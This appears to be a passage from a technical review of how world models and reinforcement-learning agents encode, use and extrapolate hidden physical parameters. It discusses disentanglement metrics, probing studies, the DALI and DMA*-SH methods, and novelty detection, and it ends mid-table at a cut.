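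Eastwood and colleagues connect these scores to identifiability. If the code has as many coordinates as there are parameters, the probe is linear, and D, C and I are all exactly 1, the code matches the parameters except possibly in order and sign. If only I and E are 1, and the weakest probe is linear, the code may still be an invertible linear mixture of the parameters.

Zheng and colleagues report both linear $R^2$ and MCC because their method rotates the code, which can't change linear $R^2$. They also test whether separate coordinates are useful by letting a controller, an image editor or a monitor act through only a few coordinates at a time. The rotation improved results on all six of these tests, although a probe with access to the whole code did as well without the rotation.

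### Where the scores go wrong

*FAVAE* (2019) points out that MIG can be high when a single coordinate holds all the factors. For example, if gravity $g$ and engine strength $e$ take integer values from 0 to 15, the single number $16g + e$ determines both. If the other coordinate is noise, MIG is 1, its maximum. If the informative coordinate then keeps only gravity, MIG falls to 0.5, even though the coordinate no longer mixes two parameters. DCI handles the mixed code better. Its disentanglement score, D, is 0 because a random forest relies on the same coordinate to predict both parameters. Completeness is still 1 because each parameter needs only one coordinate, so the two scores have to be read together.

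DCI also has flaws. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) gives an example with two factors, shape and colour, in which MIG and DCI both fall after a change that the paper argues should raise them.

*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) notes that existing formulas sort continuous values into bins to estimate mutual information, and that the result is sensitive to the choice of bins. A coordinate sorted into 8 equal bins can appear to share at most 3 bits with a parameter that has 16 equally likely values, so a code that reproduces all such parameters exactly would have a MIG of 0.75.

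*Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of these metrics, concludes that DCI with a random forest is the best all-round choice, though it needed the most computation of the metrics reviewed. The review favours measuring the different properties separately and notes that DCI with a lasso, a type of linear probe, can fail when measuring completeness. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) reports that the random-forest version is very sensitive to settings such as tree depth, which some earlier work did not tune at all. It instead proposes three information-based scores that correspond roughly to D, I and C. Only the counterpart of I requires a probe, a deliberately simple one that takes little computation to fit.

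Agreement between metrics is limited evidence that a representation is disentangled. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* found that MIG and DCI disentanglement correlate well across trained models, but cautioned that they do not necessarily measure the same thing.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic criticism of disentanglement metrics. Its tests used codes built directly from known factors, without training a network, so any misleading score had to come from the metric. Every metric tested failed in at least one common situation, and several of these situations arise with hidden parameters.

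MCC approaches 1 when parameters are highly correlated, even if the code mixes them. For example, if gravity $g$ and engine strength $e$ have equal variance, the code $(2g+e,\ g+2e)$ has an MCC of 0.89 when they are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9. DCI, by contrast, penalises the correlation itself. To avoid both problems, *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) trains on correlated data and computes the scores on uncorrelated data. This is easy in a simulator, because one can draw payload and temperature independently for the test even if they varied together in training.

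The DCI disentanglement score, D, can be perfect even when the code has lost nine out of ten factors, because the one informative coordinate encodes only one factor and D does not penalize missing factors. The test therefore also needs a readout score for each parameter, since an average could hide a complete failure on one of them.

Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four quantities linked by equations: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature fixes the resistance, and resistance and current fix the voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A code with two numbers can therefore be complete, but the metrics can't distinguish the harmless omission of the other two quantities from a real loss of information. The same problem arises with the pendulum whose designer always sets $m = 1/L$.

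A code of random numbers should have an MCC close to 0, but when it has many coordinates and the test has few samples, some coordinates will correlate with a parameter by chance. The expected MCC grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ coordinates and $n$ samples, so a random code of 512 numbers would score about 0.35 in a test with 100 trajectories. Joshi and colleagues found $R^2$ the most robust of the common metrics, but it can't detect mixing.

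Few papers on hidden-parameter methods report any of these scores. Mu and colleagues, for example, offer only plots as evidence that DOMINO separates mass from damping.

### Whether predictions use the parameter

Readout and separation are properties of the code, so measuring them does not show whether the part of the model that makes predictions uses what the code contains. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a simulated environment called PokeWorld to test both readout and use. They did not test whether each parameter had its own coordinate.

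In PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object around a flat arena. The objects look identical but differ from episode to episode in mass $m$, drag $\gamma$ and contact stiffness $k$, meaning how hard the object pushes back when the finger presses into it. The object's acceleration is

$$\dot{\mathbf v} = \frac{\mathbf f_{\text{finger}} + \mathbf f_{\text{wall}}}{m} - \gamma\,\mathbf v,$$

where $\mathbf v$ is its velocity and the two forces come from contact with the finger and the walls. The finger's force has size $k\,d^{3/2}$ when finger and object overlap by a distance $d$, leaving aside a little damping. Each parameter shows up in a different part of the motion. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a push changes the object's velocity. Stiffness affects the height and duration of the force peak at contact but barely changes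 the motion.

The available data are small grayscale images, the finger's position and velocity, touch readings, and the commanded forces. Tan and colleagues trained world models on 4,000 episodes of 64 steps. Each model predicts its own encoding of future images, and some also predict future sensor readings. Linear probes then predicted the parameters from the model's memory after 16 steps. Tan and colleagues trained the probes on 1,600 further episodes and tested them on 800 others.

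A low readout score could mean that the observations never revealed the parameter. Tan and colleagues therefore also trained a recurrent network, with the true parameters as labels, to estimate each parameter directly from the observations. They call its score a recovery reference. The scores below are for stretches in which the finger touched the object:

| Sensor readings received besides images | Sensor readings predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
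|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Finger and touch | None | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| None | Touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Finger and touch | Finger and touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference: finger and touch | – | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Giving the model touch as an input did not make stiffness readable, but training it to predict touch did, even when it received no touch readings. As with the drone's hidden parameters, the result depends on what the model is trained to predict, because stiffness has little effect on future images but a large effect on future touch. In a test with one trained model per condition, each reduction in the weight of contact moments in the touch loss lowered the stiffness score, from 0.49 down to zero.

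The network makes the parameters easier to read out linearly than they are from the raw observations. A linear model applied directly to the same 16 steps of observations scored 0.20 for stiffness and close to 0 for mass and drag. Nonlinear probes add limited evidence. Tan and colleagues report that small neural networks reproduced the linear results, but for the model that received touch without predicting it, the neural probe scored 0.00 on mass, where the linear probe had scored 0.21. A more flexible probe should be able to match a linear one, so the neural probe's zeros may reflect poor fitting and can't rule out that a parameter is encoded nonlinearly.

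The recovery reference is not an upper limit either, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. For stiffness, the reference for images and actions alone scored −0.03, while the world model that received the same inputs and predicted touch scored 0.43. One likely reason is that the reference network received only the object's position and velocity, extracted from the images, while the world model received the images themselves, which also show the finger and its overlap with the object. Training a world model directly on the parameter labels also raised the scores for all three parameters above those of the reference that used every sensor.

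To measure use, Tan and colleagues compare how strongly the forecast and the real outcome depend on a parameter. They fit one regression line to the forecast $\hat y$ and another to the simulator's outcome $y$, taking account of the starting situation and the other parameters, and divide the slopes:

$$S = \frac{\beta_{\hat y\mid\theta_j}}{\beta_{y\mid\theta_j}}.$$

The ratio is 1 if the forecast changes with the parameter as much as the real outcome does, 0 if the forecast does not change with the parameter, and negative if it changes in the wrong direction.

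Drag is the clearest example of a parameter that a model uses even though a linear readout does not recover it well. When an object glides freely, the reference network recovers drag almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. On the same glides, the linear readout score is much lower for the world model that receives and predicts every sensor stream. Yet this model's forecasts of how far the object will travel in the next 16 steps have a slope ratio of 1.04, which is close to ideal, although the forecast distances are too short on average. Over those 16 steps, an object with the highest drag in PokeWorld travels only about 36% as far as one with the lowest drag and the same initial speed.

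A model could forecast glides correctly even if a linear probe recovers drag poorly. Instead of drag, it might store two successive speeds, from which a prediction network can compute how the object will slow down. Drag depends on the logarithm of their ratio, which a linear probe can't compute. Tan and colleagues don't establish that this happens.

In the opposite failure, additional training targets put drag into another model's memory without making its forecasts use drag correctly. This model received the object's true position and velocity, and the additional targets made each parameter easy to read. For drag, the target was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed, which is proportional to drag during a glide. A linear probe then read drag almost perfectly on the glides used for this comparison, but the model forecast that objects with more drag would glide *further*. In a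 different test, where the finger pushed the object and then let go, the slope ratio was only 0.12.

A comparison of three models with the same architecture shows how readout and use differ across the parameters. The last model received the true parameter values as inputs:

| Parameter and measure | Baseline | With extra targets | With true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass: readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
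| Mass: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness: readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness: slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag: readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag: slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

Stiffness does well on both measures because the quantity forecast in that test, the peak force at contact, is also a training target. For mass, even the true value was not enough to predict a push's effect well. The effect is the difference between the outcome of the push and that of another action from the same state. The three models' errors were 0.68, 0.72 and 0.65, on a scale where 0 is a perfect prediction of the effect and 1 is the error from predicting no effect. All three did worse than always predicting the average effect, which gives an error of 0.51.

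Tan and colleagues traced much of this error to the forecasting network's training objective. They froze the memory of the model that had extra targets and trained new forecasting networks on it. A network trained to predict the encoding of future images had an error of 0.34, which barely fell when it also received the true parameters. A network trained to predict the effect of the push directly had an error of 0.19 without the true parameters.

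This experiment also shows why prediction error can't replace the slope ratio. A network trained to predict the effect of the push from the baseline model's memory also reached an error of 0.19, but its slope ratio for mass was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the network that used the other memory. Two models can therefore predict equally well on average even when one model's predictions barely depend on the hidden parameter. A test set with a wider range of masses would be more likely to reveal the difference.

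Data from a real robot support the finding about training targets. They cannot test the findings about hidden parameters, because the recordings have no labels for those. Tan and colleagues tested whether a probe could read the current force at the robot's wrist on tasks absent from training. A model that received and predicted force scored 0.88, while one that received force but predicted only encoded images scored −0.16. An untrained network with force among its inputs scored 0.91, so the 0.88 shows that training preserved the information, not that the model learned to infer it. The PokeWorld results are also limited because they come from small models, with about five million adjustable weights, and an environment with only two dimensions and three hidden parameters.

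Altering the code directly and checking how the predictions change also tests whether the code is used, as was done with the DALI method.

### Predictions over many steps

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider ask whether a world model's predictions remain accurate when it builds each one on the last. They call a model *faithful* if its code preserves the full state and if predicting the next code gives the same result as observing the next state and encoding it. Their score, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), starts from an encoded state, lets the model predict $H$ steps ahead given the recorded actions, and compares the predicted code $\hat z_H$ with the code $z_H$ computed from what actually happened:

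$$\text{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H).$$

A perfect model has an LRC of 100% at every horizon. A high LRC doesn't guarantee that the code still contains the state, because a code that has lost most of its information may be easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also use probes to check that the state can still be read from the code. Probes alone can miss errors in the predictions. When the researchers gave a planner the exact cartpole state but added noise to its predictions, the probe scores stayed perfect while LRC and reward both fell.

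The experiments covered three kinds of world model on a pendulum, cartpole and a two-jointed arm. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learn from reward as well as from observations. LeWM learns only to predict its own encoded observations, and a separate planner chooses actions from its predictions. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks from camera images even when their LRC was very low. On cartpole from images, TD-MPC2's LRC was 29.6% after ten steps, while LeWM's was 96.7%. Yet LeWM's planner earned an average return of 151, compared with 757 when the model received the true state. The planner has to look much further ahead than ten steps to swing the pole up.

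Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that agents trained on reward may succeed despite poor predictions because they learn shortcuts that work only for the task, or because their policy and value networks (a value network estimates future reward) contain the information that the predictions lack. Predictions from images are poor partly because a single image doesn't show velocity. Supplying the true velocities raised TD-MPC2's ten-step LRC to 80.8% but had little effect on its reward.

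This work studies the changing state, not hidden parameters, and the physics of each task stays the same. If LRC were applied to hidden parameters, a model could predict a constant coordinate for gravity perfectly by copying it, so including that coordinate in the average would raise the score without showing that the model uses gravity. A more informative version would leave out such coordinates and compare the predicted position and velocity with the real ones separately at each gravity setting. A model that ignored gravity would then show growing errors at the weakest and strongest gravity settings.

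## Do agents cope with parameter values they never met in training?

A world model's training loss constrains its predictions only for the settings in its training data. Suppose a mountain-car model has trained on gravities between 75% and 125% of normal, and estimates gravity as $\hat g$. It can use this estimate as it stands, or it can use

$$0.75+\max(0,\hat g-0.75)-\max(0,\hat g-1.25),$$

which equals $\hat g$ inside the training range but never drops below 0.75 or rises above 1.25. Many networks consist of units that compute $\max(0,x)$, so they can represent either version exactly, and both versions have the same training loss. At 150% gravity, the unclipped version predicts the car's motion correctly, while the clipped one is wrong by a quarter of gravity's normal pull.

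Similar errors can arise elsewhere in the agent. The encoder can estimate an unfamiliar gravity incorrectly, and the policy can select poor actions even when the predictions are right. Interpolation to new values inside the training range is safer than extrapolation to values outside it, because training settings on both sides of a new value limit how far a smooth function can stray. An extrapolated value has training settings on only one side.

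### Agents that know the true parameters

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) studied Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a world model and trains its policy on trajectories simulated with that model. They used two control tasks from CARL (Contextual and Adaptive Reinforcement Learning), a benchmark whose tasks have adjustable physical properties such as gravity. They trained agents on 100 values of one parameter or 100 pairs of values for two parameters. They tested the agents without further training on values inside the training range, values outside it, and pairs with one value inside and one outside.

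None of these is a clean test of recombination, meaning new combinations of familiar values. The training pairs come from the whole rectangle of possible combinations, so any new pair inside it has fairly close neighbours in training. Pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar value are new combinations, but they don't test recombination alone because one of the values is also new. A clean test would exclude one corner of the rectangle from training, such as strong gravity with weak motors, and evaluate the agent there.

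Dreamer's world model has a recurrent state $h_t$, which carries memory, and a random state $z_t$, which it infers from the current observation $o_t$. Prasanna and colleagues' version, the contextual recurrent state-space model (cRSSM), also receives the true parameters $c$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, c), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t).$$

The policy and the networks that predict observations and rewards receive $c$ too. For comparison, one agent trained only at the default setting, another trained on varied settings without being told the parameters, and a third received them as an extra part of each observation. In the scores below, 0 is the level of a random policy and 1 that of an expert trained at the nearest available setting:

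| Task, varying parameters and input | Test | Default setting only | Parameters hidden | Added to observation | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, pole length, images | Inside | 0.677 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Cartpole, pole length, images | Outside | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| Cartpole, gravity, images | Outside | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Walker, gravity and motor strength, state | Inside | 0.842 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.982 |
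| Walker, gravity and motor strength, state | Outside | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |

An agent that works from images struggles with unseen pole lengths, even if it knows the length. All four agents could balance these poles when they received the state instead of images, scoring at least 0.987 on the same test. On Walker, a two-legged robot, the agent that had to infer the parameters extrapolated better than either agent that knew them.

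Prasanna and colleagues also looked at the images the models reconstructed for poles of unseen lengths. The model with the length added to its observations drew the shortest or longest pole from training, much like the clipped formula above. The cRSSM drew a blurred, shorter pole when the unseen pole was shorter than those in training, and added pixels to the longest training pole when it was longer.

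### DALI: inferring the parameters instead

Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, replaced the true parameters with a code inferred from experience. Their method, DALI, adds a context encoder to DreamerV3. The encoder is a small transformer that reads the last $K$ observations and actions and outputs eight numbers, written here as $u_t$. It trains together with a separate one-step model $f$ to predict the next observation:

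$$L_{\text{FD}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| o_{t+1} - f(o_t, a_t, u_t) \big\|^2.$$

An optional cross-modal loss links the code to Dreamer's random state through two learned matrices:

$$L_{\text{cross}} = \mathbb{E}\,\| z_t - W_z u_t \|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\| u_t - W_u z_t \|^2.$$

The first term discourages the code from collapsing to a constant, because a constant can't reproduce a varying $z_t$. Röder and colleagues chose $z_t$ over the recurrent state $h_t$ to keep details of each trajectory out of the code. However, $z_t$ describes the current observation, so this loss also encourages the code to store temporary information, such as a ball's current position. DALI has nothing like Reale and Russell's shuffling to discourage this.

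In the "shallow" version, which produced the main results, the code enters only the network that infers $z_t$. Dreamer imagines trajectories without observations, so its recurrent state must carry any information about gravity from the starting point onwards. A "deep" version also supplies the code to the recurrent state, the prediction networks and the policy.

### What the theorem covers

Röder and colleagues prove that an encoder of this kind can capture nearly all the information about the parameters $c$ from short stretches of experience:

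$$I(c; u_t) \ge (1-\delta)\,h(c).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, $h(c)$ is the entropy of the parameters and $\delta$ is the permitted shortfall. The required window length $K$ grows as $\log(1/\delta)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which the system's dependence on its past decays, and the number of windows grows as $1/\delta^2$. An estimator that uses whole episodes of $T$ steps needs a similar number of samples, and therefore about $T/K$ times as much data.

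The proof assumes that the parameters stay fixed within an episode, that the dynamics change smoothly with them, and that observations far apart in time are nearly independent. The agent's actions must also be varied enough that any two settings become easier to tell apart as the window grows. No actions can meet this last condition for the pendulum if gravity, length and mass are treated as separate parameters.

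The paper's abstract overstates this theory by presenting it as proof that the encoder is essential for robust generalisation. The theorem assumes that the parameters come from the training distribution, so it does not cover extrapolation. Röder and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the policy's performance either. The theorem's comparison with Dreamer assumes the deep version. It shows that DALI's recurrent state contains at least as much information about the parameters as Dreamer's, minus a small error, but not that it contains more.

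The bound also depends on the units of measurement. For continuous parameters, $h(c)$ is differential entropy, which can be negative. In one task, gravity ranges from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² and string length from 0.15 to 0.45 metres. If both are uniform and independent, their joint entropy is $\ln 9.8 + \ln 0.3 \approx 1.08$ nats, or about 1.6 bits. A code with that much information could distinguish only about three groups of settings. Measuring string length in centimetres instead raises the entropy to about 8.2 bits, although the code and the information it contains stay the same.

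### How well DALI extrapolates

In Ball-in-Cup, the task with these ranges, the agent moves a cup to catch a ball hanging from it on a string. The extrapolation tests used gravities from 0.98 to 4.9 and from 14.7 to 19.6, and strings from 0.03 to 0.15 metres and from 0.45 to 0.6 metres. These are large changes, since a pendulum's period for small swings, $2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$, ranges from about 0.63 to 1.9 seconds across the training combinations but from 0.25 to 4.9 seconds when the test ranges are included.

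Within the training range, all methods scored between 0.92 and 0.95 on Ball-in-Cup. The extrapolation scores below include Quadruped, a four-legged robot with varying gravity and motor strength. Two of the comparison agents receive the true parameters, the shallow one as part of the observation and the deep one through the cRSSM. For Ball-in-Cup and Walker, the scores for Dreamer without parameters are derived from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report.

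| Task and input | Dreamer without parameters | True parameters, shallow | True parameters, deep | Best DALI version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, state | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.372 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images | 0.139 | 0.187 | 0.242 | 0.273 |
| Walker, state | 0.751 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Quadruped, state | 0.220 | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.389 |

The paper's headline gain of "up to +96.4%" comes from Ball-in-Cup with images, where Dreamer scored 0.139 outside the training range and DALI scored 0.273. DALI scored 0.944 on the same task inside that range, so the gain closes only about a sixth of the gap between Dreamer's score outside the range and DALI's score inside it. The advantage is also unreliable across training runs. A random DALI run beats a random Dreamer run on these tests with a probability above 0.6, which Röder and colleagues call moderate.

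Some of the drop may reflect harder physics. A ball on a three-centimetre string could be difficult for any agent to catch, and the paper's description of its scores doesn't mention correcting for difficulty, as Prasanna and colleagues did using experts. If so, the absolute scores would understate how well the agents cope with unseen values, but this would not affect the comparison between methods.

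The best version of DALI also differs by task. The cross-modal loss helped on Ball-in-Cup, but the version without it did slightly better on Walker. On Quadruped, the deep version with the loss scored best. Anyone preparing an agent for unknown conditions would have to choose a version without seeing these test results.

When one parameter was outside its training range and the other inside, DALI scored 0.683 on Ball-in-Cup from state inputs, about 51% higher than Dreamer. From images, it scored 0.603, slightly below the 0.625 scored by the deep agent that was given the true parameters.

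### Why an inferred code can beat the true parameters

Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true parameters overfit to the values they saw in training. One possible reason is that when a network trained on gravities up to 14.7 receives 19.6 as an input, nothing in its training determines how it responds. An inferred code comes from a separate encoder network, which may give nearly the same output for 19.6 as for 14.7. The policy would then act as if gravity were 14.7, which isn't ideal but is a behaviour it has practised.

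A code may also group settings by their effects. For small swings, a pendulum with a 0.6-metre string under a gravity of 19.6 m/s² has the same period as one with a 0.3-metre string under 9.8 m/s². Both values in the first setting are outside the training range, but a code for the rate of swinging would still have a familiar value. Xu and colleagues' encoder similarly placed unfamiliar joint damping on a scale it had learned from mass.

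The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. One test would be to clip the true parameters to the training range before giving them to the cRSSM. If the cRSSM then performed as well as DALI, clipping would be enough to explain DALI's advantage. But clipping would also make the code for an unfamiliar setting look familiar, so the code couldn't be used to detect that the setting is new.

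DALI does not always score higher. On Walker with images, it scored 0.758 in extrapolation, compared with 0.777 for the shallow agent with the true parameters.

### Changing one coordinate of the code

To find out what the code represents, Röder and colleagues changed one of its eight coordinates at a time by one standard deviation and compared the imagined trajectories before and after. They did this 2,500 times for each coordinate, then trained a classifier to tell altered trajectories from unaltered ones and ranked the coordinates by how well it did. A high rank shows that a coordinate has a consistent effect on the predictions, but the effect may be physically wrong.

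The sixth coordinate ranked highest on Ball-in-Cup. To examine it, the researchers let the ball swing without any action from the agent. When they changed the coordinate, the imagined ball swung faster, as if its string were shorter, and its velocity peaked earlier and higher. The abstract mentions a dimension that encodes gravity, but according to the analysis, this coordinate changes gravity and string length together.

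The faster swing is weak evidence that gravity changed, because a shorter string would have the same effect. The higher velocity peak is better evidence, because a shorter string would lower it. A pendulum released at an angle $\varphi_0$ reaches a top speed of $\sqrt{2gL(1-\cos\varphi_0)}$, so a faster swing with a higher peak requires stronger gravity or a wider release angle. The coordinate may represent something close to the rate of swinging, which depends on $g/L$. Such a coordinate is useful for prediction, but it doesn't represent each parameter separately.

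On Walker, changing the third coordinate let the imagined robot get up after a fall from which it previously could not recover. Röder and colleagues take this to mean that the coordinate represents motor strength, although weaker gravity would also make it easier to get up. Both examples show that the code affects the model's predictions, but not whether the effect is the right size, which Tan and colleagues' slope ratio would measure.

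### When the right action reverses

Gravity and string length change the dynamics gradually, but some hidden parameters change them abruptly. If a motor is connected backwards, the correct command changes sign, and averaging the policies for the normal and reversed motors gives a policy that does nothing. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for such cases and the Actuator Inversion Benchmark, which includes tasks with reversed motors and swapped controls, as well as tasks with only gradual changes.

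If $k(s)$ is the right action for a normal motor and the context $c$ is either 1 or $-1$, the agent has to compute $c\,k(s)$. A network that receives $c$ as an extra input has to build this product indirectly. The new method, DMA\*-SH, uses a *hypernetwork*, a network that outputs the weights of another network. These weights multiply the other network's inputs, so the design can form products with the context directly. Benad and colleagues prove that it can exactly represent some functions that a standard network with the context as an extra input can't.

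The method begins with a context encoder that reads recent transitions, parts of which are blanked out at random during training. It outputs eight numbers in two groups of four, with the numbers in each group positive and adding up to 1. From this code $u$, the hypernetwork $h$ computes the weights $\omega = h(u)$ of a small adapter that modifies a network's internal features $x$:

$$\tilde x = x + g(x;\omega).$$

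The world model, the policy and the network that estimates future reward all use the same adapter weights. Only prediction errors train the encoder and the hypernetwork, so the policy has to use adapters shaped by the dynamics, not by reward.

On average, DMA\*-SH scored 58.1% higher on held-out settings than an agent trained on varied settings without any context. It scored 11.5% higher than an agent with the true parameters as extra inputs, and 4.6% higher than the Decision Adapter, which feeds the true parameters to hypernetworks. Scores pooled over training and held-out settings show where the advantage arises:

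| Method | Gradual changes | Changes that need different policies | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| True parameters as inputs | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| True parameters through hypernetworks | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Inferred code as input | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DMA\*-SH | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Most of the gain over the agent without context comes from tasks where no single memoryless policy can do well in every setting. These results do not show that an agent can handle a kind of reversal it never met in training. A motor's direction has only two values, so the held-out settings in those tasks are new only in the other parameter, such as pole length.

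The codes from DMA\*-SH contained less information about the true parameters than those from simpler versions of the method, yet its agents earned higher returns. In a task with varying mass and motor direction, the codes for different masses overlapped more, which made mass harder to read from the code, while the two motor directions stayed clearly apart. Benad and colleagues argue that discarding variation in mass made the signal to the policy more consistent, and that mass had little effect on the best action.

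### Does disentanglement cause the gains?

Researchers have long hoped that disentangled codes would generalise better. *DARLA* (2017) describes an agent that learns to see before it learns to act. In its first stage it trains a $\beta$-VAE, an autoencoder that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the image $x$ from the code $z$. The second penalises codes that differ from a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. Setting $\beta$ above 1 strengthens this penalty, which usually makes the codes more disentangled. In the second stage, the agent learns a policy that takes these codes as input.

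*Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post by researchers who work on such methods, explains why disentanglement should help agents cope with unseen values. If a background changes to an unseen colour, only the part of the representation that encodes colour should take on a new value, so the policy can still rely on the rest.

This argument is strongest for factors that the policy should ignore. The policy needs the gravity coordinate, and disentanglement doesn't determine how it should respond when an unseen gravity gives that coordinate a new value. The cRSSM receives each parameter as a separate number, yet it scored only 0.374 on unseen pole lengths. On Ball-in-Cup, DALI extrapolated better than agents given the true parameters, although its most influential coordinate mixed gravity with string length. Separation is therefore not sufficient for good extrapolation,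 and DALI's gains don't appear to have required it.

The best positive evidence comes from work with images. *Temporal Disentanglement of Representations for Improved Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2022) introduced TED, which adds a classifier to an existing learning algorithm. The classifier learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations from non-consecutive pairs, which can come from the same episode or different ones. It scores each coordinate of the encoder's output separately and sums the scores, which encourages the encoder to put different factors in different coordinates.

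When colours changed to unseen values, agents with TED often kept performing well, and when they didn't, they recovered faster with further training than agents using the alternatives. TED also raised the disentanglement score of the algorithms it was added to, for example from 0.53 to 0.64 on cartpole with SVEA. But CURL, a contrastive method, scored 0.92 on the same task and still recovered more slowly, so across methods, higher disentanglement scores didn't correspond to better generalisation.

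One experiment by Dunion and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They replaced TED's classifier with a linear one and kept the rest of the method. Agents generalised less well than with TED, but better than with no classifier. However, a linear classifier only adds up weighted features, so it can't properly compare two observations. The change therefore weakened the whole training signal as well as the pressure to separate factors.

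Evidence on recombination has been mixed for years. *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that a model reconstructed handwritten digits in styles withheld from training, such as a thick 7. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), Montero and colleagues and another group both later found that disentanglement in models of the VAE family was unrelated, or even inversely related, to success on new combinations. In tests from *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, a classifier using a $\beta$-VAE's codes identified both the shape and the size of objects with 99.85% accuracy when the test images were a random sample, but its accuracy on new combinations of familiar shapes and sizes was 14.75% after adjustment for chance.

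*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of Reinforcement Learning* (2021) examined agents that reach for or push objects. For reaching, some disentanglement scores were weakly correlated with reward under unfamiliar conditions. The correlation disappeared after adjusting for how well a small network could read the true factors from the codes. More disentangled codes also tended to be more informative, which could explain their apparent advantage. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) likewise concludes that disentanglement itself did not seem useful for generalisation in these tasks. A better predictor of reward was whether the factors could still be read correctly from the codes under the unfamiliar conditions.

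Researchers still disagree about whether disentanglement helps models generalize. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) calls the relationship unclear and notes that highly disentangled models can fail on new combinations of factors when the factors interact. Physical parameters often interact. For example, gravity and string length both affect the period of a pendulum.

Rotating a code mixes its coordinates without changing the information in it, which makes a controlled test possible. Zheng and colleagues used this property to test DSReg, but their tests concerned access to individual factors and don't show whether agents generalise better to unseen parameter values.

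There is a mathematical reason to expect disentanglement to have a small effect when a policy can use the whole code. Suppose one agent receives a frozen code $z$ and another receives $Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation. If the first agent's initial weights for the code are $W$ and the second's are $WQ^\top$, both compute the same function, and plain gradient descent keeps their functions the same throughout training. With random Gaussian initial weights of equal variance, these two starting points are equally likely. On average, the two agents therefore generalise equally well, even outside the training range. Adam, a widely used optimiser, breaks this symmetry by adjusting the step size for each weight separately, so some effect is possible in practice.

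The cRSSM would be convenient for measuring that effect. One group of agents could receive gravity and string length on standardised scales, and another could receive the sum and difference of those two numbers, each divided by $\sqrt2$. Both groups would have identical information and training data. They could then be tested on a corner of the parameter rectangle left out of training, or on values outside the rectangle. Any consistent difference between the groups would have to come from whether the parameters were separated.

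## Can an agent tell that a parameter setting is new?

A context encoder returns a latent code for any experience it receives, including experience unlike its training data. It is not trained to flag such experience, and it may give an unseen gravity setting the same code as a familiar one. To detect novelty, the agent also needs to compute a score from its experience and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

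Encoders that output a probability distribution have the same limitation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) describes one that computes a Gaussian factor from each transition and multiplies the factors together. If factor $i$ has mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, the product is a Gaussian with

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\sum_i\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2},\qquad \mu=\sigma^2\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

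The variance of the code doesn't depend on the means of its factors. Twenty-five factors with a standard deviation of 0.5 give a code with a standard deviation of 0.1, whether their means agree or lie far apart. The encoder's uncertainty therefore shrinks with every transition, even if the transitions point to contradictory settings because no familiar one fits. The encoder could learn to widen its factors for strange transitions, but its training data contain no examples of them.

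### An encoder that levels off

Suppose an encoder is trained on gravities from 4.9 to 14.7 m/s² and encodes each gravity $g$ as the single number $z=\tanh(g/10)$. Many networks use tanh, which rises steeply near zero and levels off at 1.

| Gravity (m/s²) | Place in the training range | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | Lower edge | 0.454 |
| 9.8 | Middle | 0.753 |
| 14.7 | Upper edge | 0.900 |
| 19.6 | Outside | 0.961 |

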